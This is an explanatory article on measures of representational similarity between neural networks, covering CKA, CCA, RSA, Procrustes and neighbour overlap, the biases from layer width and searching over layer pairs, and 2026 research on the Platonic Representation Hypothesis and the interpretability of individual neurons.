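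Networks can function similarly without having similar representations. Almudévar and Ortega often found that layers could be stitched together well even when they could not reconstruct each other well, because a task needs only part of what a representation contains. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that pairs of networks can have the same function while their linear CKA score approaches zero.

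Almudévar and Ortega's definition suits someone who plans to train a new classifier on one of two hidden layers, because the networks' existing outputs don't matter in that case. Replacing one working network with another requires comparing their actual outputs, since networks with identical hidden layers can still give different answers.

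## Comparing how two embedding spaces are arranged

Stitching requires a task and a second network's later layers. A more direct approach is to run the same inputs through both networks and compare the resulting embeddings. Their coordinates almost never match, even when the networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, so the designer of a measure of arrangement must first decide which differences to ignore.

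Klabunde and colleagues list the differences that researchers usually ignore when comparing two spaces, and these choices form a hierarchy. The most cautious researchers ignore only the order of the units. Others ignore all rotations and reflections, which include any reordering of the units. Still others ignore every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch and shear the cloud of embeddings. A researcher can also ignore uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number, and translation, which shifts the whole cloud.

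A measure that ignores rotations, reflections and separate rescaling of each unit also ignores all other invertible linear maps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out that any such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection.

In the formulas below, X and Y are the two representations' matrices, with one row for each of N inputs. Each column is centered to average zero, which removes any translation. As before, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

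### Fitting one space to the other

Linear regression predicts Y from X, and the score is the share of Y's variance that the best prediction explains:

R²(X → Y) = 1 − min ‖XW − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

The minimum is over all matrices W. Suppose layout A stores two independent signs as (a, b), and layout B stores them as (a, ab). The best linear map from A to B reproduces a exactly but cannot predict ab at all, so it explains half the variance and scores 0.5. The score from B to A is also 0.5.

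Applying an invertible linear map to X doesn't change the score, because W can undo it. Rotating Y or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score either, but stretching it along one direction does. If layout B stored (a, 10ab), nearly all its variance would be in the coordinate that layout A cannot predict, and the score would fall to about 0.01. Information in X that is unrelated to Y also doesn't affect the score. The three numbers (a, b, ab) explain all of layout B, and still would if X had a thousand more units encoding something else.

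Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two sides equally. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If D is the width of the narrower layer and the correlations are ρ₁ to ρ_D, a common summary is

CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_D²) / D

For layouts A and B, the first correlation is 1, because both contain a, and the second is 0, so the score is again 0.5. Applying an invertible linear map to either layout doesn't change the CCA score. For example, shrinking b to a millionth of its size in layout A would leave the score at 0.5, although even a little noise would then obscure b.

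This freedom makes CCA useless when a layer has as many units as there are inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that any measure with CCA's invariance then gives the same score to every representation of full rank. In the example with two signs, there are only four inputs, and weighted sums of a, b and ab can produce any four values that average zero. A linear map can therefore turn any layout with three linearly independent, centred columns into any other, so CCA gives every such pair a perfect score. This matters in practice because some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than there are images in their training set.

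The same paper also objects that CCA discards the relative size of different directions, which carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance, and networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. The objection matters less when the reader can rescale directions freely and there is little noise.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the total, and then applies CCA. This removes noise but can remove signal too. In the layout (a, b/10), a alone accounts for just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA drops b. It would likewise drop ab from (a, ab/10), so comparing the two layouts would give a perfect score, whereas CCA gives 0.5.

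Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, written Q, and measures the distance that remains after the best one:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖

Researchers often rescale both matrices first so that each has a squared norm of 1. The distance then runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. For layouts A and B it is 1. Both layouts form the same square, but each corner belongs to a particular input, and no rotation or reflection can swap two corners on one side while leaving the other two in place. Turning layout A by 45 degrees replaces its two units with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Neither new unit corresponds to a single sign, but the distance between the original and the turned copy is 0 because Procrustes alignment undoes the turn.

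### Comparing the relations between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids fitting one space to the other. For each network, the researcher lists the distances between all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, and then correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation(distances in X, distances in Y)

The invariances of RSA depend on the choice of distance and correlation. Euclidean distances don't change when the cloud rotates. The original version of RSA compared two inputs by correlating their activations across units. This correlation subtracts each vector's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average, so it can also change the correlation. The original version then compared the lists by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. Suppose three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the third moves to 100. The distances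 change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 99 and 100, but their order stays the same, so the rank correlation doesn't change even though the third input is now far from the other two.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY compares one unit of X with one unit of Y across all inputs. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, so comparing all pairs of units is equivalent to comparing all pairs of inputs. For layouts A and B, the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 4, from matching a with a over four inputs. XᵀX and YᵀY each have two entries of 4, so each has norm √32, and CKA is 4²/(√32 × √32) = 16/32 = 0.5.

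CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling, so it cannot detect that one network's activations are a thousand times smaller than another's, even if a fixed amount of noise would make the smaller ones unreadable. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, and directions with more variance affect it more.

Neighbour overlap uses only the k inputs nearest to each input. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in the two spaces, then

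overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|

Another version, mutual nearest neighbours, divides the number of shared neighbours by k instead. In layout A, the two nearest neighbours of an input are the corners next to it on the square. Only one of them is still among its two nearest neighbours in layout B. The two spaces therefore share one of three distinct neighbours, so the overlap is 1/3, or 1/2 when divided by k. With k = 3, all the other inputs are neighbours, so the score is 1 for any two layouts. Like RSA with Euclidean distances, neighbour overlap is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. It can also miss the large-scale arrangement. If photographs form ten tight, well-separated clusters of 100 and k is 10, moving the clusters to any other well-separated positions doesn't change the score.

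The table uses all six measures to compare layout A with layout B, and with a copy of A in which b is ten times smaller. RSA uses Euclidean distances and rank correlation.

| Measure | Layouts A and B | Layout A and (a, b/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.5 | 1 |
| CCA | 0.5 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | 1 | 0.67 |
| RSA | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.33 | 1 |

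RSA and CKA scores differ most for layouts A and B, although both measures start from relations between pairs of inputs. Inputs at opposite corners in layout A are always side by side in layout B, which makes the RSA score negative. CKA also counts the diagonal of each similarity matrix, which compares each input with itself, and in this example the diagonal accounts for all of the agreement CKA measures. With 1,000 inputs, the diagonal is only a thousandth of the matrix, but its contribution is one reason to compare a CKA score with a chance baseline.

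### More permissive maps give higher scores

Almudévar and Ortega proposed a score that makes the choice of invariance explicit. The researcher picks a family of maps, finds the one that best predicts Y from X, and records the share of variance it explains. The score is the lower of the results in the two directions. For layouts A and B, both directions give the same values:

| Maps allowed | Best prediction of (a, ab) from (a, b) | Variance explained |
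|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | (a, b) | 0 |
| The same, with uniform scaling | (a/2, b/2) | 0.25 |
| All linear maps | (a, 0) | 0.5 |
| Linear maps and products of coordinates | (a, ab) | 1 |

A rotation can reproduce a correctly, but it then leaves b at full size in the second coordinate, where layout B has ab. Since b and ab are uncorrelated, the squared error there averages 2, which equals the total variance of layout B, so the score is 0. Scaling everything down reduces that error but makes a less accurate. A linear map can set the second coordinate to zero, and a map that can multiply a by b can reproduce it correctly.

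Almudévar and Ortega proved that the score never falls when the family of maps grows. The larger family contains every map in the smaller one, so the lowest achievable error can only stay the same or decrease. In their experiments on image classifiers, affine maps scored highest for every pair of layers, followed by rotations with scaling and then rotations alone. Since the theorem guarantees this order, the result mainly confirms that they fitted the maps well. The theorem does not guarantee the sizes of the differences, and some layers that looked far apart under rotation were almost identical under affine maps.

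Almudévar and Ortega then tested how well standard measures track reconstruction by rotation and uniform scaling. The R² with reconstruction was 0.937 for CKA and 0.912 for RSA, but only 0.650 for SVCCA, probably because SVCCA discards low-variance directions that the fitted map can use. They tested only simple, fully connected vision networks, and excluded convolutional ones because CKA and RSA ignore position in the image, while the fitted maps work position by position.

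A high R² also shows only that two scores rise and fall together, not that they are equal. For layouts A and B, for example, reconstruction by rotation and scaling gives 0.25, while CKA gives 0.5. Almudévar and Ortega therefore describe the standard measures as empirical proxies for usable information.

If every function is allowed, the score reflects only information content, not arrangement. Almudévar and Ortega consider it useful to be able to choose the family of functions, because researchers can match it to the intended reader. But researchers can also pick whichever family gives the answer they want, so a claim that two networks are 90% similar means little unless they report which functions they allowed.

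### What similar arrangement implies about linear readouts

The link between linear CKA and the average agreement of two linear readers, described earlier, is one case of a more general result that Harvey and colleagues derived. Given a list of target values t, the reader of X chooses weights w to maximise

(1/N) tᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target, and the second is a penalty. Harvey and colleagues set G = pC + qI, where C is the covariance matrix of X and I is the identity matrix. The number p sets the price of large outputs, and q sets the price of large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = G⁻¹Xᵀt/N, so the reader's output is

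Xw = K_X t, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/N

The best reader of Y similarly outputs K_Y t. The inner product tᵀK_XK_Yt measures how well the two outputs agree on this target. If the target values are random, uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the cross terms cancel on average, leaving

average agreement = tr(K_X K_Y)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in K_X and K_Y, which are similarity matrices adjusted for the reader's penalty. Dividing by the geometric mean of each reader's average agreement with itself scales the result to between 0 and 1. With a penalty on weights alone (p = 0), this is linear CKA. With a penalty on outputs alone (q = 0), it is CCA for layers of equal width. Penalizing both gives ridge regression, and the average squared difference between the two outputs is then the square of the GULP distance.

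The derivation also shows how to learn more from the comparison than one average. A researcher who knows which tasks matter can use them in place of the random targets. If the relevant tasks are unknown, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X) give the agreement on the best and worst possible targets. For layouts A and B, scaled so that each reader reproduces a exactly, the largest eigenvalue is 1, for the target a, and the smallest is 0, for targets such as b.

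Procrustes distance is less closely related to readouts. After a normalisation that matches the reader's penalty, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the two readers' outputs. The converse holds only when K_X and K_Y differ in just a few directions. At a Procrustes distance of 1, the average squared difference between outputs is between 0.5 and 1.5 if the matrices differ in effectively 2 dimensions, but between 0.02 and 0.06 if they differ in effectively 50.

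The second range does not necessarily mean close agreement. Suppose two layouts have 50 units each, with 25 independent signs in common and 25 that are unrelated. Their Procrustes distance is 1 and their CKA is 0.5, as for layouts A and B, but the average squared difference between their readouts is 0.02 instead of 0.5. The readouts are also smaller by the same factor, so they differ just as much relative to their size.

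*Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (Schütt, 2024) compares two representations by how easily one could tell, from the outputs of a linear readout with random Gaussian weights, which one the readout was using. The outputs are Gaussian, with a covariance that is a multiple of XXᵀ plus a noise term, so this measure also depends on each representation only through its matrix of inner products. On networks trained on ImageNet, it broadly agreed with existing measures, though it was stricter and varied less between random samples of images.

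These results cover linear regression with particular penalties. Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers to future work, and a network's own later layers are nonlinear. Even if a linear model can decode the same information equally well from two representations, they may still affect later layers differently. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, demonstrated this nonlinearity with steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length, and two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, they show that such behaviour is possible but give little idea of how common it is.

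### Do the neurons' own axes matter?

All six measures are unaffected by rotations, provided RSA uses Euclidean distances. They therefore cannot distinguish a concept that has its own unit from one spread over hundreds. If the next step is a linear map, nothing is lost, because that map can undo the rotation. But a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations just before it generally changes what the network computes.

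Other measures match units instead of rotating the space, so they depend on the choice of axes. One version pairs each unit in X with a different unit in Y and averages the correlations between partners. The best pairing between layout A and its copy rotated by 45 degrees has an average correlation of 0.71, even though the Procrustes distance is 0. Klabunde and colleagues also describe the soft matching distance, which handles layers of different widths by letting a unit divide its match among several units in the other layer.

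Whether a comparison should preserve the axes depends partly on whether individual neurons are meaningful. For several years, many interpretability researchers thought that neurons in language models mostly were not, because they often responded to seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and other ways of extracting features from combinations of neurons. Several studies from 2026 challenge this view for the neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, where the nonlinear function acts on one unit at a time.

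Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

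Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. In a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that the original architecture was part of the reason the neurons had been hard to interpret.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron develop during training makes the connection clear, but somebody who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated meanings. A shared history is good evidence that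 the meanings weren't mixed arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that the neuron now has a single meaning that a later layer could use.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role whose effects far outweighed those of the others. A judge model given a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text, and the descriptions worked best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

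It is less clear how far the sparsity result generalises. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This makes a whole prediction harder to interpret in larger models, even if each neuron is clear. These results don't contradict the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

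Other researchers looked at what neurons contribute to the output. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". The 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

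In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without any training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. A meaningful neuron can therefore be useful for steering without containing everything the layer encodes about a concept.

Studies comparing neurons with alternative axes have reached different conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders did. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those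 based on neurons. Cammarata's results for InceptionV1 suggest that AlexNet's older architecture could explain this result, but they don't test that explanation for AlexNet.

None of these studies establishes that two separately trained networks have the same neurons. Both networks could have meaningful units that represent different features. A researcher could test for shared axes by matching the units of the two networks, then randomly rotating one representation and matching again. If individual units correspond, the rotation should lower the matching score. A drop would matter for transferring a neuron's label from one network to the other or editing the same neuron in both, but not for training a new linear readout with a penalty on the squared weights, because such a readout works equally well after any rotation.

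## What distorts similarity scores

Two unrelated representations can get a high similarity score if their layers are wide, or if a researcher searches many pairs of layers and reports the best match. A score can also depend mostly on the strongest signals in each representation, even when the network's behaviour relies on weaker ones too.

### Wide layers look alike by chance

Suppose X and Y are two matrices with N rows and D columns, filled with independent random numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero. Nothing relates them, so one might expect their linear CKA to be close to 0. In fact it is about

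D / (N + D)

The diagonals of the two similarity matrices cause this. If the random numbers have a variance of 1, each diagonal entry is a sum of D squares, so it is close to D. An entry off the diagonal is a sum of D products with random signs, so it averages 0 and its square averages D. In the sum of products that CKA uses, the N diagonal entries contribute about D² each, while the other products cancel out. CKA then divides by the size of the matrices, which is about ND² from the diagonal plus N²D from everything else:

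ND² / (ND² + N²D) = D / (N + D)

The diagonal of a similarity matrix, which holds each input's similarity to itself, dominates more as the number of units per input grows. Mutual nearest neighbours, the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two spaces have in common, avoids this problem. With N inputs and two unrelated spaces, each neighbour in one space has a k/(N − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other, regardless of width.

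| Inputs (N) | Units (D) | Chance level of linear CKA | Chance level of mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls this the width confounder and proves that it also affects representations that are related. In the paper's example, increasing the width while keeping the number of inputs fixed pushes CKA towards 1, even if the true value is 0.25. A researcher who compares a pair of wide networks with a pair of narrow ones could therefore find more similarity in the wide pair even if both pairs are equally similar.

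Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like narrower layers, and the formula overstates the problem for them. Still, when Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the score that CKA could reach by chance rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88). In simulations with unrelated data, by contrast, the average CCA correlation was highest when the number of units was close to the number of inputs, and RSA stayed near 0.

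Using too few inputs relative to the number of units can inflate similarity scores. The simplest remedy is to use many more inputs than units. Another is unbiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal of each similarity matrix and corrects for the centring.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That score tends to be higher for deeper networks, even unrelated ones, because they have more pairs of layers. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while networks with 25 and 40 layers have 1,000. If the networks are unrelated and each pair's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it.

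Neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, so 1,000 pairs give fewer than 1,000 independent chances. Gröger and colleagues proved, without assuming independence, that the expected inflation is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The inflation therefore grows slowly as layers are added, but deeper networks also tend to be wider, and both depth and width raise their scores.

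### Finding the chance level by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring what score the whole procedure would produce if the two networks were unrelated:

1. Run the same N inputs through both networks, score every pair of layers, and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's matrices, using the same shuffle for every layer. This pairs each input in the first network with a random input in the second.
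3. Score every pair of layers again and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 200.
5. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with T. The threshold τ is the 191st smallest of these 201 values, so that about 5% lie above it.
6. Calculate the calibrated score, which is (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

Shuffling breaks the link between an input's position in one network and its position in the other, but leaves the width of the layers and the shape of each cloud of points unchanged. Any similarity that remains after shuffling must therefore come from something other than that link. If T is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is only 0.25, and if T is 0.15 and τ is 0.02, it is 0.13.

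The procedure has to shuffle before it takes the maximum score across layer pairs. If a researcher instead found a separate threshold for each of 1,000 layer pairs, calibrated each score and reported the best one, around 50 pairs would exceed their thresholds by chance. The best calibrated score would then almost certainly be positive. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, scores calibrated this way still rose with depth. The procedure also has to use the same shuffle for all layers, because this preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers and therefore the number of independent chances of a high score.

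The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the data are 1,000 frames from 10 videos, frames from the same video will be close together in almost any representation, so the researcher has to shuffle in a way that keeps those groups intact.

A score above a shuffled baseline also doesn't show that training produced the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Some of the difference could come from the width effect, if the untrained models spread their activations over more directions. But two untrained networks with similar architectures may also respond alike to the same sentence, which would raise their score above the shuffled baseline. Measuring what training contributed therefore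 requires untrained networks as a second baseline.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter for a prominent claim about neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure. Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions.

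Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, then measured mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10 and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16 on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

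Gröger and colleagues repeated this test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs because that measure takes a lot of computation.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
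| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After correction, the trend in shared neighbours was almost unchanged, while the trend in global measures, which use all pairs of inputs, mostly disappeared. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so its fall probably comes mainly from correcting the search over layers. All 204 model pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, but more capable language models no longer had clearly higher global scores.

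Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhoods. The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. A version of CKA that gives most weight to close pairs, and so depends on these distances, showed no alignment after calibration.

They call their hypothesis a refinement, because networks that converged to the same overall geometry would also share neighbourhoods. They also caution that similarity has no ground-truth scale, so their results can provide evidence of convergence but not prove it. The revision removes less of the original evidence than it might seem to, because Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first, found only a very weak trend, and chose nearest neighbours partly for that reason.

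### How local are the shared neighbourhoods?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement between a vision model and a language model, measured with k = 10 neighbours, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. Ten neighbours is about 1% of 1,024 inputs, and agreement stayed stable when k increased with the collection to remain at 1%. However, 1% of 15 million images is 150,000, which hardly counts as a local neighbourhood.

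Part of the fall is expected, because the test is stricter when there are many more candidates for the same ten places. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models' closest match may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's closest match may reasonably be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may reasonably be a caption about a different car of the same make.

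Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. If they are right, the neighbourhoods that survived calibration also reflect fairly coarse structure. With a million inputs and k = 10, better language models also no longer agreed more with vision models. On the original 1,024 inputs, recent language models didn't continue the earlier trend when Koepke and colleagues measured capability with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

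The captions may explain part of that last result. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models on several collections of images. The models' agreement with a vision model correlated with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Calibration didn't change the 0.66 correlation, and shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length reduced it only to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Agreement with vision did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning.

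This is good evidence that the trend didn't end with older models. It doesn't answer the objection about coarse neighbourhoods, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 inputs and k = 10. In their tests, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 with good captions, higher than CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. By comparison, two models of the same modality scored about 0.5.

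### Shared links and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian version. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Because they differ in both ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

To separate the two, You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all N inputs with N − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common. After the same calibration, this score also generally rose with model size. Across 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with the mutual nearest neighbours score was 0.968.

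They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two representations. At one setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the tree score to 34.9%. The rise in scores with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the drop itself because a stricter setting is bound to lower the scores. Models seem to agree much better on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

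A minimum spanning tree is partly local, which weakens the evidence for global agreement. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the close relationship between the two scores must come from this overlap. The finding about distances doesn't depend on how global the tree is, and it agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found for nearby inputs.

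### Does scale cause the convergence?

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, argue that convergence depends more on how a network learns than on its size. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give paired inputs similar vectors, while a second part of its training objective stops all the vectors from becoming the same. A pair could be two captions of one photograph, or two copies of one caption with different words missing. The two copies share the writer's choice of words as well as the scene, so the network may represent wording that could not be inferred from any image.

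Balestriero and LeCun proved that separately trained JEPAs for images and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their pairs relate the same underlying scenes. The proof assumes that there are finitely many scenes, that each input identifies its scene, and that training reaches an optimum that is unique up to rotation. They also bounded the mismatch when the pairs differ.

In the experiments, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same text, training on different descriptions of a scene needed 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction to reach the same agreement with vision. These results are strong evidence that size isn't the only cause of agreement with vision. They are weaker evidence that the networks have reached a common representation,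 because 0.184 is far from 1 and the test again uses ten neighbours out of 1,024. The vision model in that test had also learned from crops of single photographs, so the pair didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

Even a perfect match might not settle the philosophical part of the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between internal structures isn't enough to establish what they represent, and that finding out may require studying how a system uses them in its tasks. The 2026 results support the narrower claim that separately trained vision and language models put many of the same things in the same broad neighbourhoods. Whether this agreement grows with capability depends on the captions, the size of the collection and the measure of capability.

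### Easy features drown out hard ones

Calibration removes similarity that arises by chance, but it doesn't help when one of several real signals dominates a score. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small fully connected network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every test input. Yet in its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

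The two features had the same role at that point, since a linear readout turned each into an answer. But a plot of the layer's largest principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no obvious trace of the hard one. Similarly, most individual units responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

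One cause is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first reduced the gap in variance but did not eliminate it. Making a feature more common in the training data also increased its share of the variance, probably because the network then learned it sooner.

The second cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, one network could encode the XOR of two signs, a and b, with one unit active only for (+1, −1) and another active only for (−1, +1). A second network could use one unit for (+1, +1) and another for (−1, −1). In either network, the sum of the two units' activations is enough to determine the XOR. But the first network gives (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) the same vector, while the second gives them different vectors, so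 no function can convert the first network's vectors into the second's. Their linear CKA is 0.2, and a linear regression from one to the other explains a third of the variance, although both networks compute XOR perfectly. Two networks that each stored only a, in a single unit, would score 1 on both measures.

A wide layer can mix several of these encodings, which spreads the hard feature over more directions and leaves less variance in each. Lampinen and colleagues report that learning order and the variety of encodings together explain most of the gap. Similar biases appeared in transformers and convolutional networks and generally persisted with different optimisers, dropout and weight decay.

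### Misleading comparisons

The imbalance can make similarity scores misleading about which networks compute the same things. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature with networks trained on only one. The networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to others trained on the same tasks than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

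A high share of explained variance can hide the loss of a feature, just as a tiny error could hide a lost input in the stretched network. If the hard feature accounts for 5% of a layer's variance, a map could explain the other 95% and still lose that feature completely. CKA is even less sensitive to weak signals, because it squares the variance of each direction. If the easy and hard features each varied along a single direction, with 50% and 5% of the variance, the easy one would count a hundred times as much.

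Something similar happens in large models. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with long captions. CKA between the two modalities reached 83–92% of the level that two vision models reached with each other, but RSA reached only 51–58% of it. The three strongest directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. With only those three, RSA between the modalities was 0.75, and adding the weaker ones lowered it to 0.55. CKA alone would therefore have missed most of the disagreement in the weaker directions. Those directions weren't just noise, because models of the same modality agreed on them.

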